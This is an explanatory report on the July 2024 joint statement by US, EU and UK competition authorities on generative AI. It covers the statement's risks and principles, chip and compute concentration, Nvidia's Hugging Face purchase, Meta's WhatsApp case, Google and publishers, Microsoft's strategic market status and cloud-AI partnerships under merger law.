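# The July 2024 joint statement by US, EU and UK competition authorities on generative AI

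## What the statement says and where it came from

On 23 July 2024 the heads of four competition authorities issued the *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products*. Lina Khan signed as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Jonathan Kanter as assistant attorney general for antitrust at the US Department of Justice (DOJ), Margrethe Vestager as the European Commission's competition commissioner, and Sarah Cardell as chief executive of the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video in response to a user's prompt. A foundation model, such as the one ChatGPT runs on, is a large AI model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks.

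The statement Vestager and colleagues issued is three pages long. It does not create law, impose new duties on companies or open any case. The law firm Mintz noted in *Top Competition Enforcers in the US, EU, and UK Release Joint Statement* (2024) that it does not mention specific enforcement actions. On the day of publication, the CMA told reporters that signing did not change its merger review process for Microsoft's deals with the AI developers OpenAI and Inflection, or for Amazon's deal with the AI developer Anthropic. Companies paid attention to the statement because of who had signed it. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2024) called it the first collective account of how these jurisdictions would approach antitrust enforcement in AI.

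### Competition authorities and the AI stack

A competition authority is a public body that polices how companies compete. Its main concern is market power, a firm's ability to raise prices, lower quality or exclude rivals without losing its customers. Having market power is generally lawful, but authorities intervene over how a firm acquires or uses it. They have two main tools for this.

Merger control lets an authority review a deal that joins two businesses, usually before it happens, and block or change it if it would weaken competition. This power covers only deals that meet the legal test for a merger, so an investment or partnership that stops short of a purchase may escape review. Authorities can also act against the abuse of market power, which US lawyers call monopolisation and European lawyers call abuse of dominance. For instance, a firm might make customers of one product take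 a second one (tying) or favour its own services over those of rivals that depend on its platform (self-preferencing). Such cases usually start after the conduct has begun, and they can take years.

The signatories apply these ideas to the "AI stack", the layers of supply behind an AI product. The bottom layer is specialised chips, for which Nvidia is the leading supplier. Most developers get access to these chips by renting computing capacity from cloud companies. Developers also need data and expert staff. The higher layers are the models, the services through which other businesses obtain them, and the applications people use, such as chatbots, search engines and office software. Cardell's April 2024 *Opening remarks at the American Bar Association (ABA) Chair's Showcase* included a chart of where five large firms (Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple) stood in this stack. All five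 developed models. Google was present in every other category on the chart except social media, and Microsoft in every one except social media and mobile ecosystems. A company present in several layers can rent computing capacity to a start-up while competing with it for customers.

### The text in order

The authorities begin by declaring a shared aim of working, each under its own laws, for effective competition and the fair treatment of consumers and businesses. They add that their legal powers differ and that their decisions "will always remain sovereign and independent". They are writing together because the risks, if they materialise, will probably cross borders. They promise only to share an understanding of the issues "as appropriate" and to use their respective powers "where appropriate". The statement does not oblige any authority to follow another's decision, and the FTC stressed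 in its own announcement that US decision-making would stay independent.

In the next passage, headed "A technological inflection point", the authorities acknowledge "many unknowns" about where generative AI is going, but think it could become one of the most significant technologies of the past couple of decades. Such turning points can bring new ways of competing and so give newcomers a chance. The authorities want to prevent tactics that would shut newcomers out, and they commit to acting on the risks "before they become entrenched or irreversible harms".

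They then set out three risks:

1. **Concentrated control of key inputs.** Foundation models need specialised chips, large amounts of computing capacity, data at scale and technical expertise. A small number of companies could exploit bottlenecks in these inputs and gain outsized influence over how the technology develops.
2. **Entrenching or extending market power.** Large digital firms already have strong positions at several levels of the stack. They could use them, including their control of the channels through which AI reaches people and businesses, to fend off disruption or turn it to their own advantage.
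3. **Arrangements between key players.** Partnerships and investments are widespread. Some may do no harm, but major firms could use others to "undermine or coopt competitive threats".

The statement's wording is conditional almost throughout. The signatories accuse no one of breaking the law, and they say that assessing the risks will involve looking at how AI business models shape firms' incentives.

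The statement then sets out three principles that the authorities expect "will generally serve to enable competition and foster innovation". Fair dealing means that firms with market power refrain from exclusionary tactics, which discourage others from investing. Interoperability means that products from different firms can work together, and the authorities apply it to both AI products and their inputs. They warn that they will closely scrutinise any claim that interoperability requires sacrificing privacy or security. Choice, the longest entry, covers lock-in, meaning contract terms or technical barriers that make it hard to change supplier, and partnerships that sidestep merger enforcement or give an incumbent undue influence over a newcomer. It also covers writers, artists and publishers, whose work trains AI models. If they have only a few possible buyers, those buyers have monopsony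 power, which is market power held by buyers, and can dictate terms. The statement also mentions monopsony in its inflection-point passage, but does not list it among the three numbered risks.

A shorter passage covers algorithms other than generative AI, such as pricing software. Price-fixing usually requires competitors to communicate, but if rival sellers feed confidential data to the same program and follow its recommendations, their prices may move together without anyone meeting to agree on them. The signatories list the sharing of sensitive information, price-fixing and other collusion as risks, along with unfair price discrimination, where a seller charges customers different prices for the same thing. This part of the statement was the closest to existing enforcement. A law-firm analysis on JD Supra noted that the DOJ had already filed statements of interest, giving the government's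 view, in other parties' lawsuits alleging price-fixing by algorithm.

The last passage is about consumers. Its pledge comes only from the CMA, the DOJ and the FTC, which "have consumer protection authority", and not from the European Commission. The three warn that AI can "turbocharge" deceptive practices. Two of their examples are firms that deceptively or unfairly use consumers' data to train models, and firms that train on business customers' data and so risk exposing commercial secrets. They also want people to know, where relevant, when a product they buy or use employs AI.

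The UK's CMA has had stronger powers to enforce this pledge since 2025, when it became able to rule on breaches of consumer law and impose fines itself. Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*, counted 20 investigations opened under these powers by October 2026, against companies including Ryanair, Trainline and Microsoft. When Meta launched its personal AI agent Muse in the UK in November, the CMA (2026) said that ordinary consumer law applies to such products, so the information customers receive must be clear and not misleading, and the terms must be fair.

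### The CMA's review of foundation models

Much of the statement's structure comes from earlier work by the UK's CMA. The CMA began a review of foundation models on 4 May 2023, according to the case page for *AI Foundation Models* (2023), after the UK government had asked regulators to consider how they could support the development of AI. That September it published a first report and seven draft principles, summarised in *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*. The CMA was fairly hopeful, saying that foundation models might let a wider range of firms challenge market leaders, though a handful of companies could also use them to gain or entrench market power.

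In the CMA's announcement of 11 April 2024, Cardell said the authority had been "curious" when it started its work but had developed "real concerns" after studying the market more closely. The update paper published that day, the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2024), counted over 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. This count shows how connected the firms were, but is little evidence of harm by itself. The CMA accepted that such deals can help competition and may be essential to independent developers.

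The CMA argued that some large firms could steer the market because they controlled both the inputs that model developers need and the products through which models reach users. These firms also had an incentive to do so, because AI threatened the markets where they were already strong, such as search. From this the CMA derived three risks, which the later joint statement lists in the same order: firms that control critical inputs might restrict access to them, powerful incumbents might distort customers' choice of AI services, and partnerships might reinforce existing market power.

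The four authorities kept this scheme but loosened the first risk. The CMA had warned that firms might restrict access to inputs. The statement's list refers instead to concentrated control, and restriction is mentioned only in the earlier passage on the inflection point. Other phrases changed little. The CMA had worried that incumbents would use partnerships to "quash competitive threats", which became "undermine or coopt" in the statement. Its concern that some deals "may have been structured" to avoid merger rules became "sidestepping merger enforcement".

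The principles changed more. Between September 2023 and April 2024 the CMA cut its principles from seven to six by merging flexibility into choice, as its *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024) explains, and the joint statement has three.

| CMA, September 2023 | CMA, April 2024 | Joint statement, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to key inputs | Kept | No principle; inputs appear as the first risk |
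| Diversity of models and business models | Kept | A phrase under choice |
| Choice | Kept | Kept |
| Flexibility to switch or use several models | Merged into choice | Lock-in, under choice |
| Fair dealing | Kept | Kept, without the named practices |
| Transparency | Kept | One sentence in the consumer passage |
| Accountability for outputs | Kept | Absent |
| Interoperability discussed, but not a principle | Discussed under choice | A principle of its own |

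The most important omission is the CMA's principle that developers should have "ongoing ready access" to computing capacity, data and expertise, which was its answer to the first risk it identified. The statement keeps that risk but has no principle that owners of scarce chips or data should supply others. Its fair dealing principle covers a refusal to supply only if the refusal counts as an exclusionary tactic. The statement does not mention open-source models, which the CMA had called an important force for competition. It also replaces tying, bundling and self-preferencing, which the CMA had named under fair dealing, with the general phrase "exclusionary tactics".

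The joint statement adds a separate principle of interoperability, a concern for content creators and a passage on algorithmic pricing. Raising interoperability to a separate principle was bold, because some of the companies and experts the CMA consulted had doubted that it was technically feasible for the underlying models.

### Parallel work in Washington and Brussels

The statement resembles the CMA's paper, but the other signatories had been asking similar questions, and three of the four authorities already had a standing forum for discussing them. The DOJ, the FTC and the European Commission launched a Joint Technology Competition Policy Dialogue on 7 December 2021, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission hold Fourth U.S.-EU* dialogue announcement. Kanter, Khan and Vestager held its fourth meeting in Washington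 in April 2024, the same month Cardell gave her speech there, and discussed AI and how to keep merger control fit for digital markets. The CMA joined these three authorities in issuing the July statement.

The European Commission had opened a consultation on generative AI on 9 January 2024. Its announcement, *Commission launches calls for contributions on competition in virtual worlds* (2024), invited comments by 11 March and said that officials were checking whether they could review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI under EU merger law. A workshop followed in June, as Sidley's *Artificial Intelligence Tops Agenda for Global Competition Authorities* records, and by then the French, Portuguese, Hungarian and Austrian authorities had published papers or begun market studies.

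In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information for a study, without alleging wrongdoing. The cover letter (FTC, 2024) is dated 24 January, and the agency announced the orders the next day, the date given in Akin Gump's *FTC Launches Inquiry into Generative AI Investments and Partnerships* (2024). The orders concerned Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. The FTC asked for the agreements and the reasoning behind them, the governance rights they conferred, their effect on product releases and competition, and anything the companies had given to other governments about the same deals. The commissioners voted 3–0 to issue the orders.

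### Why the authorities wanted to act early

The signatories give their reason only briefly, as "learning from our experience with digital markets". Cardell had been more candid in April, when she said that, with hindsight, competition authorities could "almost certainly" have responded faster to the large online platforms of the previous 10 to 15 years. The worry is that markets can tip. When a service improves as it gains users or data, an early lead can grow until one or two suppliers control the market, and a fine imposed years later does not bring back the rivals who left. The CMA thought some AI markets might work this way, though not all of them would.

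Squire Patton Boggs read the promise as a shift from punishing harm after it happens to preventing it. That reading fits Europe better than the United States. The EU had the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules in advance for the largest platforms, and the UK had just passed a comparable law, while Congress had not passed anything similar. The signatories promised only to use their "available powers", which for the two US agencies meant studies, merger review and lawsuits under existing laws.

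It is also unclear who the promise applies to. The analysis on JD Supra objected that the authorities do not specify what counts as generative AI, or which markets, ecosystems and firms they mean, and advised companies to ask whether an authority could plausibly treat their business as an AI market. The CMA had named six companies in April. The July statement refers to "large incumbent digital firms", "major firms" and "key players", with no threshold of size or market share. Some vagueness was probably unavoidable, because four authorities applying different laws would have struggled to agree on one definition of market power, and naming firms could have looked like judging them before any investigation. But the signatories also do not say how much influence over a start-up is "undue", a question the CMA already faced in the Microsoft and Amazon cases.

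## Control of chips, compute, data and talent, and the reach of existing platforms

The first two risks in the joint statement concern opposite ends of the supply chain. Upstream, the firms that own the inputs a developer needs to build a model might withhold them or set harsh terms. Downstream, a developer with a good model still has to reach users, many of whom spend their day using a search engine, messaging app or office suite that belongs to another company. A firm can be strong at one end without being strong at the other, as with Nvidia, which sells the leading AI chips, and Meta, which owns WhatsApp.

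### The argument from scarce inputs

Vestager and colleagues give the first risk in a few sentences and leave out much of the reasoning. In full, it needs four premises:

1. Developers cannot build foundation models without specialised chips, large amounts of computing capacity (compute), data and expert staff.
2. A few firms control these inputs.
3. Those firms gain by restricting access or by attaching conditions to it.
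4. Developers who lose access have no adequate way round.

If all four premises hold, the owners of the inputs can decide who competes. The authorities assert only the first outright and present the other three as conditional.

Anthropic's spending commitments illustrate the need for compute. The company, which develops the Claude models, disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing that Fortune reported in November 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of sales at that rate. Anthropic blamed its operating loss for the quarter mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Scarce capacity could explain such contracts, but so could a company misjudging its own growth. The commitments also show that an independent developer can still obtain compute on this scale if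 investors and suppliers believe it will be able to pay.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high. If better methods matter more than extra chips, a newcomer with good researchers might catch up on fairly modest hardware.

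But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which use chips, and a developer needs more chips to serve customers after training. So a developer can commit to huge spending even if its training runs are relatively small. Algorithmic progress makes it cheaper to match last year's best model, but it helps less against a rival that has the same algorithms and more chips.

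Concentration is clearest in chips. In mid-2024 the bank Mizuho put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at between 70 and 95 per cent, a wide range that shows how hard the market is to measure. 鲍, in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, still describes Nvidia as dominant but names Broadcom and AMD as serious competitors. Broadcom works with Google on processors built for particular tasks, and AMD has deals worth billions of dollars with AI labs and cloud operators. In cloud computing, the CMA's market investigation found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of UK spending on cloud infrastructure, with Google a distant third. Those shares cover all kinds of computing in one country, so they are only a rough guide to who controls the capacity that AI developers want.

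Data and talent fit the second premise less well. Much training data comes from the open web, although Google also has YouTube and its search index. Experts can leave to start a rival, as the OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic did. Large firms can outbid smaller ones for staff, but they cannot control expertise as fully as a supplier can control its chips.

The third premise, about incentives, needs the most support. A company that only sells chips has little reason to withhold them from a model developer, because each developer is another customer. Some economists go further and argue that a monopolist can already take its full profit through the price of the input, so it would gain nothing by driving out the businesses that buy it. This reasoning is much weaker when the supplier competes with its customers, as Google and Microsoft do when they rent computing capacity to other model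 developers. It is also weaker when a customer could grow into a threat to the supplier's main business. A supplier can also use its market power without refusing to sell to anyone, by offering more of a scarce chip to customers who also buy its less popular products.

Whether developers have an alternative to Nvidia's chips depends on how easily they can switch. Many have written their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and would have to adapt and test that code to use another chip. This is easier for a large lab with its own engineers than for a start-up, and it may become easier for everyone as AI does more of the programming. On current evidence, the need for compute and the concentration of chip supply are well established, but an authority would have to prove case by case that a supplier was restricting access and that developers lacked alternatives.

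### The argument from distribution

The second risk could arise without any shortage. Even if compute were cheap and plentiful, a platform's owner might still keep rival AI products away from users, provided it had both the ability and the incentive to do so.

The ability to hinder rivals comes from controlling a route to users, such as the default setting on a device, the interface through which businesses connect to a messaging app, or a bundle of office programs. The incentive comes from AI's threat to the owner's existing business. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for a hotel recommendation does not see the advertisements beside a page of search results. A search company can respond by improving its own service, which is ordinary competition, or by making rival assistants harder to find or use.

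It is doubtful that established platforms have this ability. ChatGPT found its first users through its own website, without help from an established platform. Later entrants may find this harder, since people who already have an assistant in their phone or office software have less reason to look for another. But many users will also welcome an assistant inside an app they already have, so a platform's decision to add one is poor evidence of harm by itself. Authorities need to show that the platform's owner blocked or handicapped the alternatives.

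### Strong entry and continued dependence

Critics of the statement argued that the market was open to newcomers. Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, made this case in August 2024, quoting the law professor Jonathan Barnett, whose analysis pointed to strong entry into generative AI. In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House official, counted "at least five frontier AI labs", meaning developers of the most capable models.

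Several independent developers are at the frontier in 2026, which would be surprising if the owners of chips and clouds had been cutting them off since 2024. This is a good argument against the view that those owners have already closed the market. It also gives authorities a reason to be patient, because intervening in a market with several strong competitors can do damage too.

However, Barnett and Baasch were describing rivalry among models, while the first risk concerns what the models depend on. Five labs can undercut one another's prices and still depend on one main chip supplier and a few cloud companies, some of which own stakes in the labs. To find out whether this dependence does harm, an authority would have to examine what the labs pay, what conditions their suppliers attach, and whether a lab could switch suppliers. The number of labs doesn't show this, and it is even less relevant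 to whether their products can reach users through other companies' platforms.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

The US inquiry into Nvidia involves both risks. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face, which runs the most widely used site for sharing open AI models that developers can download and run themselves. *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026) puts the total at $12.93 billion, including $11.9 billion for shareholders and up to $1 billion to retain employees. Hugging Face's site hosts more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, and its users include over 18 million developers and 200,000 companies.

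On 28 October Reuters reported that the DOJ was asking whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of an important distribution point for AI. Reuters relied on two unnamed people, but CNBC separately confirmed that an inquiry existed, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). The DOJ has not publicly stated its concerns. 鲍 reports that a spokesperson declined to comment on the department's work but said that under President Trump it would keep prioritizing the development of superintelligence.

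The worry is that Nvidia could make models on Hugging Face run best on its own chips, or give rival chipmakers' tools less prominence. A developer choosing a model would then also be choosing a chip, often without thinking about it. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open source and to let it work with other chip and cloud suppliers. It has a commercial reason to keep at least part of that promise, because popular open models create demand for its chips. Developers can also copy open models to another site, though moving the 18 million users would be much harder.

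Hess (2026), in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*, describes a DOJ antitrust investigation of Nvidia that extends well beyond this deal and has gone on for years, beginning under President Biden and continuing under Trump. Officials have examined Nvidia's purchases of Run:ai, whose software helps AI chips run more efficiently, and SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules work on supercomputers. They have also examined its agreement to license technology from the chip start-up Groq and recruit its engineers.

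According to 鲍, officials want to know whether Nvidia offered customers larger allocations of chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. If it did, Nvidia would have used a scarce product to win sales in markets where it faces more competition. That would come close to supplying the missing premise about incentives, and it would make a much stronger case than market share does, but so far investigators have only asked the question.

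By 29 October the DOJ had reportedly not publicly issued a "second request", a formal demand for more information that delays completion of a merger. It had not challenged the purchase either. Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027.

### Rival AI assistants in WhatsApp

The European Commission's case against Meta is the clearest example of the second risk. In May 2022, Meta opened an interface that let businesses of all sizes exchange messages with WhatsApp users. AI assistants began using it too, starting with Luzia in April 2023, followed by Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT in late 2024 and Perplexity in April 2025. Schrepel (2026), in *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)*, reports that on 15 October 2025 Meta barred general-purpose assistants from the interface, immediately for new providers and from 15 January 2026 for existing ones, but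 kept its own assistant, Meta AI, on WhatsApp.

The Commission opened an investigation in December. In March 2026 Meta readmitted the rivals but charged them for each message, at rates that ran from €0.0490 in the cheapest countries to €0.1323 in the dearest. At those prices, 20 replies to one user would cost the provider about €1 to €2.65, which is hard to recover from someone using a free chatbot. The Commission concluded that the fee had the same practical effect as the ban.

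On 9 June the European Commission ordered Meta to restore the old terms, including free access, within five working days. This was an interim measure, which protects competition while an investigation continues. The Commission can impose one only if it finds an infringement "at first sight" and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm. *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (European Commission, 2026) describes the order as the Commission's second under the present rules, after one against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

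Meta argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the exclusion, and that the fees had restored meaningful access. The Commission rejected all three arguments, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The first has some economic force, since people can open ChatGPT without WhatsApp, but it carried less weight in law. A 1998 judgment, *Bronner*, generally requires an authority to show that a facility is indispensable before it can force a dominant firm to share it. In *Android Auto*, decided in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice dropped that requirement for infrastructure that a firm had developed for others to use. Schrepel found that the WhatsApp order was the first Commission decision to follow this approach.

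The Commission also held that Meta could not claim that sharing would weaken its incentive to invest, because Meta had already chosen to open the interface. This is reasonable for WhatsApp, but it could discourage other companies from opening their platforms, since they might be unable to close them or start charging later. The order does not settle what fee, if any, would be lawful.

Meta said it would appeal, according to ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026). The order can last up to three years, and Teresa Ribera, Vestager's successor as competition commissioner, hopes to decide the case before then. The Commission has shown that Meta excluded competing assistants while keeping its own, but it has not yet finally found that Meta broke the law.

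### Google and publishers' content

In December 2025 the Commission also opened an investigation into how Google uses publishers' articles and YouTube videos for AI. The case tests the joint statement's concern about monopsony power over content creators. Publishers usually let Google show their pages in search results without charge because the links bring them readers, who see their advertisements or subscribe.

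Google can use a publisher's article to answer a question in AI Overviews, the summaries it places above its search results, and the reader may never visit the publisher's site. A publisher could refuse this use, but would gain little if it also lost visibility in search. The Commission is examining whether Google imposes unfair terms in this way. It is also examining whether Google's control of YouTube data puts rival developers at a disadvantage, since Google has access to the videos but rivals may not use them for training.

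Content creators have other buyers, since OpenAI and other developers have paid some publishers for licences, so AI developers as a group are unlikely to hold monopsony power over every publisher. The narrower claim against Google is more convincing, because an OpenAI licence does not replace the readers a publisher would lose by disappearing from Google Search. Competition law can deal with Google's terms for publishers, but whether developers need permission to train on published work is mainly a question of copyright.

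Google announced an opt-out for publishers in June 2026, as UK regulators ordered it to let publishers restrict the use of their content (The Express Tribune, *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out*, 2026). The Commission then sent publishers a questionnaire about the opt-out, with answers due by 28 August. Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*, suggests that the replies may determine whether the opt-out is enough. Even if opting out does not affect a newspaper's search ranking, Google can still summarise the same news from its competitors. Each publisher therefore has a reason to stay in, although all of them might do better by leaving together.

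French publishers have continued to challenge Google since it launched AI Overviews in France on 22 July. *Google AI summaries* (Euronews, 2026) reports that daily newspapers complained to the national competition authority in August. Five other publisher groups took their evidence to the Commission at the end of October, according to *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026). The investigation was still open then and could lead to a fine of up to 10 per cent of Google's global annual revenue.

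### Microsoft's business software

The UK's CMA has taken a different approach to Microsoft, using a law that does not require it to prove an abuse first. Since January 2025 it has been able to give a company "strategic market status". To qualify, a company must exceed a turnover threshold and have both substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance in a digital activity linked to the UK. The status allows the CMA to impose conduct requirements, which are rules written for that company, as the law firm Macfarlanes' *Getting down to business* explains. It creates no detailed duties by itself and does not mean that the company has done anything wrong.

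The CMA opened its Microsoft investigation on 14 May 2026. It covers products such as Windows, Word, Excel, Teams and the AI assistant Copilot, which together have more than 15 million commercial users in the UK. In its launch announcement, the CMA asked whether bundling, default settings and poor interoperability were limiting customers' choices. The concern for AI is that an employer who already pays for Word and Teams will take Copilot because it comes with them or works better with them, even if a competitor's assistant is better. Customers may also prefer one supplier and one bill, so before writing any rules the CMA would need to work out whether they choose Copilot for convenience or because Microsoft obstructs its competitors.

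On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed to give Microsoft strategic market status. The consultation has closed, and the CMA published the responses on 2 December, according to the page for its *Proposed decision* (2026). EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) reports that the designation would cover five digital activities, and the CMA has named AI features, interoperability and cloud licensing among the subjects for possible further work. The CMA has nine months from the launch of its investigation to decide, so the deadline is in mid-February 2027.

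The CMA has been gentler on cloud services. In 2025 its cloud investigation recommended that it consider the same status for Amazon and Microsoft in that market. On 31 March 2026 the CMA chose not to investigate whether to do so for the time being, a decision that Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions around use* called a surprise. Amazon and Microsoft had announced voluntary changes to give UK customers more choice. In October the CMA reviewed their progress and concluded that they could do more, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). In the UK, Microsoft may soon face binding rules on the software through which Copilot reaches office workers, while its supply of computing capacity remains subject mainly to voluntary promises.

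## Partnerships, investments and hiring deals

Microsoft built much of Copilot on models from OpenAI, a company it does not own. The third risk in the joint statement concerns such relationships. A large firm may gain influence over a possible rival through an investment, a supply contract or a licence, and so avoid the merger control that would apply if it bought the company. Vestager and colleagues feared that major firms could use these ties to "steer market outcomes in their favour", but conceded that some of them "may not harm competition".

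That concession is easy to justify, because a young AI developer needs billions of dollars and a great deal of compute, and the large cloud companies have both. Their investment can keep the developer in business as a separate competitor, whereas a takeover would end its independence.

These deals could harm competition in several ways. An investor with a share of a rival's profits loses some of that income when it wins customers from the rival, so it has less reason to compete hard. A developer that relies on its investor for compute may avoid launching products the investor would dislike. The investor may also learn enough from the relationship to copy the developer's work. How likely these harms are depends on contract terms that companies mostly keep secret.

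### Inside three partnerships

The FTC's January 2024 orders gave its staff access to those terms. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), covers the three partnerships named in the orders, using information the five companies supplied up to September 2024. To protect the companies' secrets, the staff blacked out many passages and often wrote only that "at least one" partnership had a given term, so readers can seldom tell which partnership had it. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

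The amounts below come from press reports and company announcements that the staff collected.

| Partnership | Investment | Developer's commitment to buy cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any commitment tied to the latest $4 billion invested |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

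In return, the cloud companies received equity or rights to profits and, according to press reports, a share of revenue. They gained few formal votes. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft had only an observer's seat on OpenAI's board, which it gave up in July 2024. Other terms gave the investors more influence. At least one contract entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions. Another effectively barred the developer from releasing a model through its own service before releasing it on its partner's cloud, or from selling substantially better models directly, so customers would have little reason to bypass the investor.

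At least one investor could also see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on the outputs of its partner's models. Some engineers worked inside the other company, which one respondent called "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. All three cloud companies develop their own models, and one described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model could compete. A respondent also mentioned the risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research.

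Executives at one cloud company agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a developer. This is some of the most direct evidence for the third risk, because it suggests that an investment may have replaced a competing model. However, it comes from one meeting at one company, and all three cloud companies continued to develop models.

Developers gained from the partnerships too. They received technical help, access to the investor's business customers, and discounts on compute, some much larger than certain advertised discounts. Other developers may have found it harder to get compute as a result. In 2023 one of the cloud companies wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing power but could not sign long contracts. The staff did not know whether this had since changed, and a general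 shortage of chips would have caused some of the problem anyway.

Leaving a partner can be slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving them 17 months later. Amazon and Google also design AI chips that developers can rent only through their clouds, so a developer that builds on those chips must change both its chips and its cloud to leave.

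### Following one investment round the circle

The staff used the term "circular spending" for deals that require the developer to spend much of an investment on the investor's services. The simplest example is Amazon's first $4 billion investment in Anthropic. Under a September 2023 contract, Anthropic reportedly had to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. Amazon would thus receive as much in cloud revenue as it invested, while keeping its stake in Anthropic.

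Amazon still pays for its stake, because it has to run the data centres. Suppose, for illustration, that serving Anthropic costs Amazon 70 cents for every dollar of sales. Amazon then pays out $4 billion in cash and $2.8 billion in running costs, and receives $4 billion in revenue, so the $4 billion stake costs it $2.8 billion net. The risk is also lower than it looks. One cloud company noted that it could resell the equipment's capacity or use it internally if its partner ran out of money.

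Suppliers in many industries lend customers the money to buy their products, and a developer short of cash may welcome the arrangement. But a rival cloud company that offers cheaper computing cannot win spending that Anthropic has already promised to Amazon unless it can also replace the investment. One of the companies said publicly that separate teams handled its investment and its cloud contract. However, the staff found documents suggesting that several respondents saw the two as linked, and one listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for partnering.

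### The dissent

The FTC announced that all five commissioners had voted to let the staff publish the report, but the two Republicans objected to its fifth section, on how the partnerships might affect competition. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) argued that a study of three partnerships, finished within a year, could not support broad conclusions about the industry or even about those partnerships. The staff themselves had written that the effect on competition was beyond the report's scope. Ferguson thought readers should skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

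This is a fair criticism of any forecast drawn from the study. The staff had evidence from the five companies in the deals, but not from the rival clouds, start-ups and customers that the deals might have hurt. The criticism does not weaken the staff's account of the contracts, which both dissenters thought worth publishing. Ferguson, who became FTC chair three days later, also accepted the basic worry about incumbents. Ferguson wrote that AI might be the most significant challenge yet to the dominance of the large technology firms, and that the FTC had to make sure those firms did not control AI innovators to blunt the threat. Holyoak (2025) wrote in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* that the report left "no doubt" that Google, Amazon and Microsoft played significant roles in shaping AI markets. Holyoak wanted any later study to examine whether contracts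 between such companies restricted free speech.

### When influence counts as a merger in the UK

The UK has one of the widest merger laws, and it still did not reach most of these partnerships. The CMA can review a deal only if it creates a "relevant merger situation". Two businesses must first come under common ownership or control, for which UK law recognises three levels:

1. **Material influence** is the ability to affect a company's policy, meaning its strategy and behaviour in the market, for instance by vetoing proposals. A shareholding above 25 per cent normally gives this.
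2. **De facto control** is the ability to decide that policy without a majority of the votes.
3. **Legal control** is a controlling interest, usually more than half of the votes.

Moving up a level of control counts as a new merger. The deal must also meet a size test, based on the target's UK turnover or on a combined share of at least 25 per cent in supplying some product or service. The CMA generally has four months to refer a completed deal for an in-depth investigation, counted from completion or from when the important facts became public, whichever is later.

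The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) shows how a large partnership can escape merger review. Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. The CMA later concluded that this had given Microsoft material influence over OpenAI, but it had seen no reason to investigate at the time because OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, the CMA again declined to investigate because it thought the level of control had not changed. By then it was too late to review the original influence, so the CMA could review the partnership only if Microsoft's influence increased to de facto control.

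That chance seemed to come in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employee who wanted to join him, most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. The CMA opened its investigation on 8 December. It found that Microsoft had received less than an hour's notice of the dismissal and had little direct contact with the board. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's executives and staff also influenced the outcome.

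Microsoft admitted that it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since 2019, while OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even that much influence. OpenAI later sent the CMA examples of how Microsoft could put pressure on it, but the published decision leaves out most of them. In one, OpenAI proposed a collaboration in early 2023 with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. OpenAI raised it with Microsoft, and the collaboration did not go ahead.

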